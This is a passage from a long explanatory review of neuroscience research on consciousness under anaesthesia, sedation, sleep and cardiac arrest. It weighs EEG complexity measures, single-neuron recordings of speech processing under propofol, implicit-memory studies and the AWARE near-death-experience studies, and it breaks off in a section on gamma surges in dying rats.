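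The lack of reports after propofol and xenon is harder to interpret. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 volunteers had dreams and forgot them. For propofol, how unlikely this is depends on *r*, the chance that someone who had an experience recalls it, and nobody measured *r* at this dose. The group was also small. Even if a third of people given this dose of propofol would report a dream, a group of six would report none about 9% of the time. In Valli's experiment, volunteers woken from lighter propofol sedation described an experience in 73% of interviews. The three-drug experiment therefore gives good evidence that complexity can stay high while an unresponsive person dreams, but weaker evidence that low complexity means there was no experience.

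### Measures that need no pulse

PCI requires a magnetic coil, a full EEG cap and often a brain scan to aim the coil, so hospitals cannot easily use it during operations. Several groups have looked for a substitute in the resting EEG. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, applied Lempel-Ziv compression to EEG recorded without a magnetic pulse and found that complexity fell under propofol. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, used the simpler measure of how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. In Sarasso's volunteers, this slope became much steeper under propofol and xenon but stayed close to its waking value under ketamine, and it correlated strongly with PCI.

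Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, used a computer model of 84 connected brain regions to study why resting activity should predict the response to a pulse. The regions fluctuated independently when their connections were weak and settled into one stable pattern when the connections were strong. A pulse produced a complex response only at an intermediate strength, where the model's resting activity also kept reorganising, which they call fluidity.

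They then measured fluidity in the resting EEG of 15 volunteers from the three-drug experiment, five per drug. Fluidity separated wakefulness from anaesthesia in all ten volunteers given propofol or xenon. The ketamine results were inconsistent, and one volunteer had higher fluidity under the drug than awake. Plain Lempel-Ziv complexity separated the two states in all five volunteers given propofol but in only three of the five given xenon. Breyton's and Colombo's teams both reused the three-drug data, so their results are not independent tests of whether these measures track experience. Any flaw in the original reports also affects their results.

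### Dreams at low complexity: the Oslo study

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, compared people with and without experiences on the same drug, which the three-drug experiment could not do. They gave 20 volunteers at the University of Oslo propofol until the volunteers responded only when someone called their name loudly and pinched a shoulder muscle. The researchers applied up to 300 magnetic pulses, recorded a minute of resting EEG, and then woke the volunteer while the drug was still running to ask, "What did you experience?" and "Did you experience anything?" They did this up to three times per person, 52 times in all.

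Volunteers reported an experience after 24 of the 52 attempts to wake them and no experience after five. The other 23 attempts produced no interpretable report because the volunteer did not wake, did not answer or made no sense. About 83% of the 29 interpretable reports described an experience. Across all 52 attempts, the share preceded by an experience could be anywhere from 46% to 90%, depending on whether the volunteers had experienced anything before the other 23. Some reports were vivid, such as one volunteer's account of being part of a wolf pack.

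The researchers used PCIst, a variant of PCI that measures how often the brain's response switches between different states, compared with the activity before the pulse. PCIst has a different scale, so the original PCI's cut-off of 0.31 does not apply. They also calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resting EEG.

| Measure | Awake, eyes closed | Sedated, experience reported | Sedated, no experience reported |
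|---|---|---|---|
| PCIst | 53.6 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| Resting Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.270 |

Both measures fell sharply from wakefulness to sedation, as in earlier work. Neither differed reliably between awakenings with and without reported experience, and PCIst was higher on average when people reported no experience.

With only five reports of no experience, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. But that small number does not affect the results from volunteers who did report experiences. Their average PCIst was well under half its waking level, and Bajwa and colleagues say that the sedated values largely overlapped with values typical of states that researchers call unconscious. A low reading is evidence against experience only if it is more common in people without experience than in people with it. None of the six people who dreamed in the three-drug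 experiment had a low PCI, but most of the Oslo volunteers who reported experiences apparently had low readings.

Timing may explain some of this. The pulses took about ten minutes and stopped a minute before the awakening, so a short dream could have begun after they ended. The Oslo paper describes a sleep study by Nieminen and colleagues in which the brain's response to a pulse differed between dreaming and dreamless sleepers, but only for pulses given just before they woke. Timing is a weaker explanation for the resting EEG results, because that EEG came from the final minute before the awakening.

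The data were also noisy. The volunteers moved as they woke, the cap shifted, and a researcher had to hold the coil by hand. Only 35 of the recordings with pulses under sedation were usable.

Some volunteers may have made up their experiences, since propofol can make people talkative as well as forgetful. To guard against this, the Oslo team repeatedly told them that a report of nothing was just as interesting as a dream. After each awakening, the team asked them to repeat five words and to name the countries of real and invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely named a country for an invented city. This doesn't prove that the dreams occurred before the awakening, but it makes it less likely that the volunteers made them up entirely.

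The experiences may instead have been real but limited, and complexity may measure how rich an experience is. Complexity also dropped when awake volunteers closed their eyes, which removes much of what they experience. But when researchers woke people from a stage of non-REM sleep, resting complexity had no robust relationship with how varied or vivid their dreams were.

Bajwa and colleagues conclude that low complexity is not grounds for calling a state unconscious. That seems right for the resting EEG, but it goes a little beyond their evidence for the original PCI, because they used a variant of it and a lighter dose than Sarasso's team. Their volunteers woke when pinched, but Sarasso's did not. A surgical patient with a very low PCI may well be having no experience, but the Oslo results make it unsafe to assume so from the PCI alone. A high PCI in someone who does not respond is better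 evidence of experience than a low PCI is of its absence, because high values in unresponsive people have mostly been found in states that they later describe as dreams.

### Telling disconnection from unconsciousness

A person who dreams under sedation has lost contact with the surroundings but not consciousness. If a measure is lower under sedation than in wakefulness, that comparison alone cannot show whether it fell with the loss of contact or only with the loss of consciousness. In *Distinct EEG signatures differentiate unconsciousness and disconnection during anaesthesia and sleep* (2022), Casey, Tanabe and colleagues therefore sorted awakenings into three groups: experience that included the surroundings, experience that did not, and no experience. They recorded from 256 electrodes and analysed the 20 seconds before each awakening. They first looked for differences under dexmedetomidine,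 then checked them under propofol and in natural sleep.

When volunteers lost contact with their surroundings, slow waves grew in the middle of the frontal cortex and fast activity fell in the temporal lobes, which process sound. When they reported no experience, their EEG differed from that of dreamers in fewer regions, mostly along the midline and in the left parietal lobe. In those regions, fast activity was weaker relative to slow activity.

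In 2024, the same group tested ten EEG measures that other researchers had proposed as signs of consciousness. Most also varied with volunteers' contact with their surroundings. Signalling from the front of the brain to the back fell when volunteers became disconnected, but it didn't differ between those who dreamed and those who reported nothing. The weakening of this feedback under propofol may therefore reflect the loss of contact with the outside world and not the loss of experience, which matters for theories that tie consciousness to frontal feedback.

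Two other measures did track the difference between dreaming and no experience with both drugs: the slope of the resting EEG, which Colombo's team had used, and permutation entropy, which measures how irregular the signal is from moment to moment. Under propofol, Lempel-Ziv complexity was lower when volunteers reported no experience than when they dreamed, but under dexmedetomidine it was not. The propofol result seems to conflict with the Oslo study. Oslo's five reports of no experience may have been too few to show the difference, or the last 20 seconds may be more informative than the last minute.

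Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018), in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, looked for the same distinction in the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, mostly using older recordings. In REM sleep and under ketamine, the pulse set off weaker alpha waves (8–12 cycles per second) than in awake people. In non-REM sleep and under propofol, it set off weaker low-gamma waves (30–40 cycles per second). Comparing awakenings from non-REM sleep with and without reported experience supported the same pattern. That comparison is the most useful part of the study because no drug was involved and the sleepers were in broadly the same state, but it included only seven people.

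### Blood flow in the thalamus and cortex

Scheinin and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow as a sign of how hard each part of the brain is working. They scanned the 39 men from Valli's experiment under propofol or dexmedetomidine and later in sleep.

Compared with a normal waking scan, both drugs reduced relative blood flow across much of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. The reduction began under light sedation, while the men were still answering questions. Staying awake for 30 hours without any drug had a similar effect. Researchers who compared only waking people with anaesthetised ones might have mistaken this widespread reduction for the distinguishing sign of unconsciousness.

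To remove the effect of the drug, the team compared scans from before and after a man woke at the same dose. The difference then shrank to a few regions: the thalamus, the angular gyri in the parietal lobes, and the front and back of the cingulate cortex, which runs along the midline. These regions became more active when the men woke and less active when they became unresponsive. The evidence for the decrease is weaker for propofol, because only two of the 13 men who had woken became unresponsive again at the same dose, so the team had to compare two different doses.

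Scheinin and colleagues call this network fundamental for human consciousness, but the men reported some experience in 80% of the interviews after sedation. So most of them were conscious in both of the states being compared. The states differed in the men's contact with the room and their ability to respond. The network may also be essential for experience, but this comparison can't show that.

Thalamic activity is not a universal marker even of contact with the surroundings. A later experiment on 160 men, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, found lower thalamic activity in disconnected volunteers under propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, but not under S-ketamine, one form of ketamine.

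The frontal cortex may also be less important for experience than comparisons with wakefulness suggest. According to Mass General's *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans*, complexity and connectivity at the back of the brain fell by similar amounts in sleep and under anaesthesia, but in the prefrontal cortex they fell further under anaesthesia than in sleep. The extra loss could be an effect of the drug or reflect how much harder it is to wake an anaesthetised person than a sleeping one.

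### Rats that woke under anaesthesia

In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from rats breathing a constant dose of sevoflurane, high enough for surgery. The researchers had used a fine probe to deliver carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, to either the prefrontal or the parietal cortex. The rats given it in the prefrontal cortex woke while still breathing the same dose of anaesthetic. They turned upright or tried to, and some regained full mobility. The rats given it in the parietal cortex showed no sign of waking.

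The team measured connectivity partly as coherence, or how closely the rhythms at different electrodes keep in step. They also measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the ongoing EEG, without applying a pulse to the brain. The table gives averages for the fastest rhythms they studied and for complexity over the frontal cortex.

| Condition | Coherence, carbachol in prefrontal cortex | Complexity, carbachol in prefrontal cortex | Coherence, carbachol in parietal cortex | Complexity, carbachol in parietal cortex |
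|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, no anaesthetic | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Sevoflurane | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Sevoflurane and carbachol | 0.38 (rats woke) | 1.0 (rats woke) | 0.32 (no waking) | 0.97 (no waking) |
| Sevoflurane stopped | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.0 |

In the rats that woke, coherence stayed low until the researchers turned off the sevoflurane, as did signalling between the frontal and parietal cortex in the faster rhythms. These measures apparently tracked the anaesthetic rather than whether the animal was awake. Complexity recovered about as much in the rats that did not wake as in those that did, and slow waves faded in both groups. Noradrenaline, another transmitter linked to arousal, also raised complexity and reduced slow waves without waking the animals.

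The connectivity result is more damaging. A rat that gets up and walks is very probably conscious, so consciousness does not seem to require normal coherence in these fast rhythms. Pal and colleagues accept that the loss of coherence might still affect what the animal experiences or how well it thinks. Maschke, Duclos and Blain-Moraes (2022), in *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, describe other cases in which supposed signs of unconsciousness, including disrupted connectivity and low complexity, appear outside unconscious states.

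The complexity result is more ambiguous, because Pal's team judged consciousness by whether the rats woke. A rat that lies still with a complex EEG may have no experience, in which case complexity is a poor sign of consciousness. Or it may be dreaming, like the volunteers given ketamine, in which case complexity correctly indicated consciousness and the rat's behaviour was misleading. Researchers can't tell which is true, because a rat can't describe its experience after waking, as a human volunteer can.

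## Learning and language processing that leave no memory

The EEG combines the activity of large groups of neurons, so it shows little about individual neurons. Katlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, recorded single neurons in seven people having epilepsy surgery under propofol. Many of the neurons fired differently depending on the meaning of the words the team played, much as they do in awake listeners. The patients reported no memory of the words afterwards.

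### Recording in the operating theatre

Drugs had failed to control these patients' seizures, and the surgeons were about to remove the front of one temporal lobe, including part of the hippocampus. They first removed the outer tissue, which exposed the hippocampus. Then, with the patients' prior consent, they paused the operation for about half an hour and inserted a Neuropixels probe, which is thinner than a human hair and can record hundreds of individual neurons at once.

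Three patients heard tones and four heard stories from a podcast, each for about ten minutes. The team recorded 172 neurons during the tones and 375 during the speech. For comparison, it recorded 356 neurons in ten awake people who heard the same podcast while in hospital for seizure monitoring. Three people took part both awake and anaesthetised.

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies with the paper. It corrected the paper in mid-2026 and issued a second *Author Correction* (2026) on 1 September. The figures here come from the exchange with the referees, so some may differ from those in the corrected paper.

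### The odd-tone task

The team played a low tone and a high tone in random order, one to three seconds apart. One pitch made up 80% of the tones and the other 20%. Halfway through, the team swapped the common and rare pitches so that a neuron that preferred high tones would not be mistaken for one that detected rare tones. Only two of the three patients heard this version, so the results on rarity come from their 150 neurons.

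The researchers trained a computer program to identify tones from the neurons' firing, using part of each recording for training and the rest for testing. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The program identified the pitch correctly about 65% of the time, but its accuracy in telling rare tones from common ones was at most 53%. In one of the two patients, its accuracy on rare tones was no better than chance over the whole session. It distinguished them better using slower electrical signals from the same probes, with an accuracy of 62% at best.

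The program became better at detecting rare tones as the session went on, and worse at telling the pitches apart. Sameer Sheth, the neurosurgeon who helped lead the study, told Scientific American (*The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*) that the rare tones could not be decoded at all in the first few minutes. The team originally called this change learning and titled its paper "Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus". Two referees objected, and one pointed out that a listener can grasp the structure of such a task almost as soon as the first rare tone plays, so learning need not appear as a steady improvement over ten minutes.

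The referees suggested several other causes. The probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others, although the team's software found no sign of this. Neurons might also have grown less responsive to the common tone. Finally, the anaesthesia might have become lighter. The team thought this unlikely because the recordings came from a stable part of the operation, but they did not have the brain monitor's records. Lighter anaesthesia could explain the apparent learning, and it would also make experience more likely. The team replaced "learning" in the title with "plasticity", a broader word for change in how neurons respond.

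The team also trained a small artificial network to tell two tones apart, and found that it could pick out the rare ones without being trained to. A simple circuit can evidently perform this task, so a person whose hippocampus performs it isn't necessarily listening.

### Tracking a story

To study meaning, the researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. The list for "cat" is close to the one for "dog" and far from the one for "pen". For each neuron, they fitted a formula that predicted its firing from these numbers, then tested it on words they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were weak but better than chance in all four patients. Most neurons distinguished several categories of meaning, and some responded differently to nouns than to other words.

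The team also calculated how unexpected each word was, using the language model GPT-2. This quantity is called *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10. A rare word can have low surprisal in the right context. "Bathwater" is uncommon, but almost no other word fits after "throw out the baby with the".

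| | Anaesthetised | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 10 |
| Neurons | 375 | 356 |
| Neurons whose firing varied with surprisal | 246 (66%) | 245 (69%) |
| Average correlation between firing and surprisal | 0.06 | 0.04 |

About 5% of neurons would pass this test by chance, so the result is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in firing.

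The claim that the neurons predicted upcoming words is harder to assess. While one word was playing, a neuron's firing carried some information about the meaning of the next few. But neighbouring words in a story are usually related. If "doctor" is soon followed by "hospital", a neuron that responds to medical words will carry information about "hospital" before it arrives, without predicting anything. The authors accepted this point and added that the results do not necessarily show active prediction beyond a sensitivity to context. Their abstract still says that the neurons predicted information about upcoming words.

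An early version also reported that future words were easier to decode under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. A referee found this suspicious, because nobody would expect an anaesthetised brain to predict better than a waking one. A fuller analysis found no reliable difference between the two states for any of the next five words.

Another referee worried that a neuron could seem to track grammar when it was responding to some other regularity in speech, such as longer pauses after nouns than after verbs. The team added the awake comparison partly in reply, but it only partly addresses the worry, because a neuron that tracks timing should do so in an awake listener too. Word length did strongly affect firing in all four patients.

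After several rounds of revision, the referees said their concerns had been resolved. The finding that hippocampal firing carries comparable amounts of information about speech under propofol and during wakefulness looks sound. The evidence for learning and prediction is weaker.

### Broken patterns in the auditory cortex

A neuron whose response to a common sound has weakened with repetition will respond more strongly to a rare one, even if the brain has formed no expectation about what comes next. In a harder test that separates this adaptation from expectation, researchers play vowels in groups of five, such as "ah ah ah ah ee". The last vowel is a *local* oddity because it differs from the four before it. If nearly every group ends this way, a group of five identical vowels is a *global* oddity because it breaks the longer pattern. To detect a global oddity, the brain has to keep track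 of the pattern across groups.

Nourski and colleagues used this test in 2018 with six neurosurgical patients who had electrodes inside the skull. They recorded brain responses while the patients were awake, sedated but still responsive, and unresponsive under propofol. When the patients were unresponsive, the auditory cortex still reacted to a local oddity, but areas beyond it no longer did. Reactions to a broken pattern had disappeared everywhere.

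The reaction to broken patterns had already weakened greatly under sedation, when the patients could still respond to the researchers. A person who doesn't show it may therefore be too drowsy to follow the pattern rather than unconscious.

These results seem to conflict with the hippocampal ones, because following the sense of a story ought to be harder than noticing a missing "ee". Practice may explain the difference. The patients had understood speech for most of their lives but had to learn the vowel pattern during the experiment. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that as propofol took effect, people stopped responding to clicks before they stopped responding to words, which also fits this explanation.

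The two teams also recorded from different parts of the brain. One of *Nature*'s referees suggested that the hippocampus may recognise patterns whether or not a person is conscious, while the higher auditory areas depend more on consciousness. But information about words presumably reaches the hippocampus through the cortex, so some of those higher areas must still be doing a good deal of processing.

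### Levinson's staged crisis

If the anaesthetised brain processes speech, it might also keep some trace of it. Bernard Levinson reported a test of this in 1965. During surgery on ten deeply anaesthetised dental patients, the anaesthetist staged an emergency by interrupting the surgeon, announcing that the patient's lips were too blue, giving some oxygen and then saying that the operation could continue. A month later, Levinson hypnotised the patients and asked them to relive the operation. Four repeated the anaesthetist's words almost exactly, four others became very anxious, and two reported hearing nothing.

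The experiment had no comparison group of patients who had heard something harmless, so it is unclear how many would have become anxious anyway when asked to relive an operation. Levinson also knew what the anaesthetist had said and could have unintentionally guided the patients towards it. Hypnosis increases that risk because it tends to make people more suggestible and more confident in memories that may be false. Four nearly exact repetitions would still be hard to explain as luck, but the experiment cannot rule out prompting.

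### What the controlled studies found

The meta-analysis by Linassi and colleagues excluded studies that tested memory under hypnosis and studies without a control group, so Levinson's would have been excluded for both reasons. It covers 61 studies with 3,906 patients, who had general anaesthesia or sedation so deep that they did not respond to shaking. Typically, researchers played words to patients during the procedure and later tested their memory indirectly, for example with word completion.

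Some studies used a stricter version of the word-completion test, called the process dissociation procedure. In one part, patients must complete "pen" with any word except one they heard during surgery. A patient who heard "pension" and still gives it as an answer evidently does not recognise it from the operation. The procedure separates implicit from explicit memory well, but it does not show whether the patient experienced the word when it was played.

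The studies divided their patients into 119 groups, and 43 of the groups (36%) showed implicit memory. A whole group counted as positive if it showed an effect, so the share of patients who formed such memories may not be 36%. If the drugs abolished all memory and each group had a one-in-20 chance of a false positive, about six groups would have been positive, far fewer than 43. But the true excess is probably smaller than this suggests, because studies that use several tests have more chances of a false positive, and journals may be more willing to publish positive results.

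The effects were not evenly spread:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for implicit memory (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Deep sedation against general anaesthesia | 0.10 (0.01–0.76) |
| Patients with severe illness against healthier patients | 3.48 (1.18–10.25) |
| Benzodiazepine before general anaesthesia against none | 0.35 (0.13–0.93) |

Linassi's team suggests that general anaesthesia left more traces than sedation because the anaesthesia was light. Most patients under general anaesthesia, but none of the sedated patients, had a paralysing drug, which lets an anaesthetist give smaller doses of the other drugs without the patient moving. Anaesthetists also tend to give smaller doses to very ill patients, whose hearts may not tolerate more.

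If this is right, some implicit memories may date from times when patients were briefly conscious. But two members of the team who did not know the memory results rated how deep each drug regimen was, and under general anaesthesia their ratings did not reliably predict which groups showed implicit memory. The intervals in the table are also so wide that none of these differences is well measured.

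### Processing without experience, or experience without memory

Katlowitz and his co-authors believe that the patients were unconscious. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* presents their conclusion that understanding language does not require consciousness, and that consciousness may instead depend on coordination between brain regions. Martin Monti, a neuroscientist who studies disorders of consciousness, also cautions against concluding that the patients were awake without anyone noticing. His comments appear in 虎嗅网's *说谁不爱学习呢* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article.

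Blindsight is independent evidence that the brain can process information that a person does not experience, or at least does not report experiencing. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, describes people with brain damage who say they see nothing but can identify a cross on a screen when made to guess. They are awake and answer immediately, so forgetting is a much less natural explanation than it is under propofol. But Augusto also lists anaesthesia as a state of complete unconsciousness, which assumes what is in question here.

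Sleep is a closer parallel. In *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*, researchers played invented words and their translations to people in deep sleep. The sleepers later matched the words to their translations better than chance, so their brains must have registered what the translations meant. But people sometimes dream in deep sleep, so the same two explanations remain possible here.

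Alternatively, the patients may have heard some of the story and forgotten it. Such forgetting does happen, since patients in the forearm studies followed commands that they could not remember later. In the story study, the patients' lack of memory is especially weak evidence against this reading, because propofol impairs memory and surgeons soon removed the tissue in which neurons had been tracking the story. The patients still had the hippocampus on the other side, but any memory trace on the recorded side may have been lost with the tissue.

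A patient might also have been dreaming about something else while the hippocampus tracked the podcast. The patient would then have been conscious but would still have processed the speech unconsciously.

### What would tell the readings apart

Researchers could test whether the processing needs experience by playing a story in a repeated-awakening experiment like Valli's. If it doesn't, the neurons should track the story equally well whether people, when woken, report hearing it or report experiencing nothing. Tracking should also continue at doses where patients have stopped obeying commands to move an unparalysed hand.

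If forgotten experience explains the results, the tracking should be strongest in people who respond to commands or describe parts of the story on waking, and it should fade as those signs disappear. Implicit memories should likewise form mainly while patients are responsive. These predictions are hard to test in the hippocampus because few people have electrodes there. Researchers could test them in patients who already have such electrodes for seizure monitoring, if those patients agreed to be sedated.

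### Which theories each reading would trouble

Unconscious processing of the story would be a problem for any theory on which understanding speech is enough for experience. It would also challenge some versions of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its systems. The theory is compatible with unconscious processing of single words. But a defender who also claims that only the workspace can combine words over several seconds would have to explain how these neurons became sensitive to context.

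Recurrent processing theory ties experience to feedback loops, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. The paper lists it among the theories that fit its results, but it fits only if propofol interrupts the relevant loops. The artificial network in the study depended on recurrent connections to detect the rare tones. If the hippocampus works in a similar way, some recurrent processing continues under anaesthesia, and a defender of the theory would have to explain why it produces no experience. One answer is that the theory concerns the sensory cortex and not the hippocampus.

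Forgotten experience would instead be a problem for theories that require widespread coordination, including global workspace theory and the theories behind PCI. Propofol disrupts that coordination, so a patient who followed the story despite the disruption would be a serious counterexample. But if the patient followed it because the anaesthetic was light, the coordination might have been largely intact, and the case wouldn't count against these theories. Researchers would need to measure coordination and experience at the same time to tell whether a patient was a counterexample.

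Whichever reading is correct, the results also weaken Dennett's argument that anaesthetised patients feel no pain because the brain never finishes analysing signals from the wound. The brain seems to analyse speech much further than his account would suggest. Pain may be different, however, and none of these experiments measured how the brain analyses it.

### Why the recordings do not settle it

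A brain signal changes the odds that a person is having an experience by this ratio:

P(signal | experience) / P(signal | no experience)

Awake patients who hear and experience a story show this kind of firing, so the top half of the ratio, the probability of the firing given experience, is high. The bottom half is the probability of the same firing in people who experience nothing, and the two readings disagree about it. If the firing occurs just as often in those people, the ratio is 1 and the signal is no evidence of experience, but if it never occurs in them, the signal proves experience. The close match between awake and anaesthetised patients, the study's most striking result, fits both readings.

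Evidence from other studies does favour unconscious processing to some extent. The neurons tracked speech in all four patients who heard it, so if tracking required experiencing the story, all four must have experienced it. If 30% of patients under this kind of anaesthetic hear what is going on and forget it, the chance that all four did so is less than 1%. If only 5% do, the chance is about six in a million.

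These calculations treat the patients as independent, although the same hospital anaesthetised them in a similar way. If its methods left most patients able to hear, four out of four would not be surprising. In Russell's trial of midazolam and alfentanil, 72% of patients obeyed commands, and at that rate the chance of four out of four would be about 27%. But the referees understood that the brain monitor's score had stayed between 45 and 60, a usual range for surgery, and there is no particular reason to think these patients were so lightly anaesthetised. So at least some of the tracking probably happened without any experience of the story. That conclusion depends on how common forgotten awareness is, which the recordings cannot show.

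## Cardiac arrest: what survivors recall and what brain recordings show

Much of the brain's electrical activity continues under anaesthesia, but most of it stops soon after cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's blood supply. Most survivors recall nothing from this time, but 10% to 23% report a *near-death experience*, according to *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025). The review *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest* found three studies that listed the most common features. In the largest, 85% of the people who had a near-death experience felt peace, 70% saw or felt light around them, and 70% felt that they were outside their body. Some researchers argue that these experiences happened while the brain was inactive.

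### How quickly the brain stops, and what compressions restore

A person whose heart stops usually becomes unresponsive within about ten seconds. The EEG slows and then goes flat, typically within half a minute. Neurons store very little energy, so they need a constant supply of oxygen and glucose to run the pumps that keep sodium and potassium on the correct sides of their membranes. According to Martial and colleagues, when the pumps fail, neurons may become easier to excite and may release large amounts of the chemicals they use to signal to each other.

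*Lapses of the Heart* notes that the small blood flow from chest compressions may be enough to delay permanent damage, and that some areas of the brain may get no blood while others get a little or even more than usual. A few patients regain consciousness during compressions although their heart has not restarted. The term "cardiac arrest" therefore covers both states with no blood flow to the brain and states with some. An experience that occurs twenty minutes into resuscitation, during chest compressions, occurs in a brain that is receiving some blood.

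### AWARE II

*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) reports AWARE II, a 25-site study of what patients experience during cardiac arrest. Researchers tried to reach patients in hospital while staff were still resuscitating them. They brought a tablet that displayed an image, headphones that played words, an EEG machine, and a sensor that estimates the brain's oxygen level through the forehead. They later interviewed the survivors who were able to take part.

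| Stage | Patients | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest in hospital | 567 | |
| Survived | 53 | 9% |
| Completed an interview | 28 | 53% |
| Reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness | 11 | 39% |

Of the 28 people interviewed, 17 (61%) reported nothing of this kind. The 11 who did are only 2% of the original 567, but we don't know what most of the others experienced, because 514 died and 25 survivors weren't interviewed.

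The researchers sorted the memories into four groups. Two patients remembered coming round during compressions, two remembered doing so after resuscitation, three had dreamlike experiences, and six had a "recalled experience of death", Parnia's term for a near-death experience. These add up to 13, so some patients presumably fell into more than one group. The team also collected accounts from 126 people who had survived an arrest outside the study. Big Think quotes one survivor who dreamed that the police had caught them in somebody else's house, and that a fisherman then sang a sea shanty over them in the rain. Another remembered floating just below the ceiling of the intensive care room and watching what was happening below.

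Some of the 126 survivors had turned real medical events into delusions. This suggests that some sensory information reached their brains, but it could have done so in intensive care, days after the arrest.

### The hidden image and the three fruits

A patient who really saw the room from the ceiling might be able to identify the image on the tablet, and a patient who could hear might remember the words. None of the 28 identified the image, and one identified the words "apple", "pear" and "banana".

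Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring awareness in cardiac arrest studies*, objected that the three fruits are among the first anyone would think of. If one person in 30 would guess the same three, the chance that at least one of 28 people would do so is about 61%, so the single success is very weak evidence that anyone heard the words. Less familiar words would have made a much better test.

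The failure to identify the image is also weak evidence against the claim that people can see without their eyes, though it gives the claim no support. Only six of the people interviewed had a near-death experience. If 70% of them felt outside their body, as in the study mentioned above, about four had any chance of seeing the tablet from above, and they might not have looked at it.

The tablet and headphones could also have revealed implicit memory, but too few people survived for the researchers to test this properly.

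### The Dutch study and the first AWARE

Pim van Lommel, a Dutch cardiologist, published the first prospective study of near-death experiences in 2001. In a prospective study, researchers decide in advance which patients to question and approach all of them, so people with a remarkable story are not over-represented. The first AWARE study followed in 2014 and was much larger than AWARE II, but it did not record EEG in the same way.

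| Study | People interviewed | Near-death experience |
|---|---|---|
| Van Lommel (2001) | 344 | 18% |
| AWARE (2014) | 140 | 9% |
| AWARE II (2023) | 28 | 21% |

AWARE II's higher rate may be due to chance. With six cases among 28 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 41%, a range that includes both earlier results. Most people in each study did not have a near-death experience.

The 140 people in the first AWARE study came from 2,060 cardiac arrests. According to *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, 39% of them felt they had been aware but had no explicit memory of any event. Their reports resemble the white reports of Valli's sedated volunteers and are open to the same doubt, since a person who wakes in intensive care after days of confusion may feel that something must have happened.

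A further 2% described seeing or hearing events from their own resuscitation. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2014) reports that one of these patients had a verifiable period of awareness when the researchers did not expect the brain to be working. This is the strongest case from either study, but it is only one, and the patient was being resuscitated. *What happens in the brain when we die?* also points out that the study did not exclude memories that patients pieced together from what they knew or expected. The researchers had placed pictures on high shelves, where only someone looking down could see them, but The NESS (2022), a sceptical blog, concludes that the study failed to show that near-death experiences are anything more than a product of the brain.

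Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, published by a society for psychical research, describes a well-known case from van Lommel's study in which a man accurately recalled seeing what happened to his dentures while his brain was supposedly not functioning. No one had set up a test in advance or recorded his EEG, so the case can't show what his brain was doing or how he came to know about the dentures.

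### EEG rhythms an hour into resuscitation

In AWARE II's most surprising result, Parnia and colleagues reported near-normal EEG rhythms in some patients as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though the oxygen reading from the brain averaged 43%, well below the usual 60% to 80%. They suggested that these rhythms might be a marker of consciousness and of near-death experiences.

The team had EEG from 85 patients. Van Lommel and Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who has studied near-death experiences for decades, examined these data in a letter, *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity* (2024). They counted 53 patients with an interpretable recording (a different group from the study's 53 survivors). The EEG was flat or suppressed in almost half of them, and about half had some near-normal activity. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had any EEG data, and neither had explicit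 recall, so no patient had both a usable recording and a remembered experience.

Greyson and van Lommel infer from this lack of overlap that the rhythms are not a marker of conscious experience. That goes too far, because no patient had both an EEG and a memory, so the study could not have found a link even if there was one. Parnia's suggestion and their rejection of it are both untested.

The recordings themselves may also be unreliable, because compressions shake the electrodes, defibrillators send large currents through the body, and muscles produce electrical signals. According to Martial's letter, the team also seems to have classified the EEG from screenshots, without analysing the frequencies in detail. Even a clean recording of delta waves, the slowest of these rhythms, would be hard to interpret, because they are also typical of deep sleep and propofol anaesthesia, with or without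 dreams.

### Surges of fast activity in dying brains

Other researchers have recorded the brain as it dies, when no later report is possible. In 2013, Jimo Borjigin's laboratory at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of rats while recording their EEG. Space Daily's *A 2013 University of Michigan study on rats* (2026) reports that within 30 seconds of the arrest, fast *gamma* waves surged and were more coherent across the brain than when the rats were awake. Gamma waves accompany both wakefulness and REM sleep, so some researchers think such a surge could produce vivid experiences.

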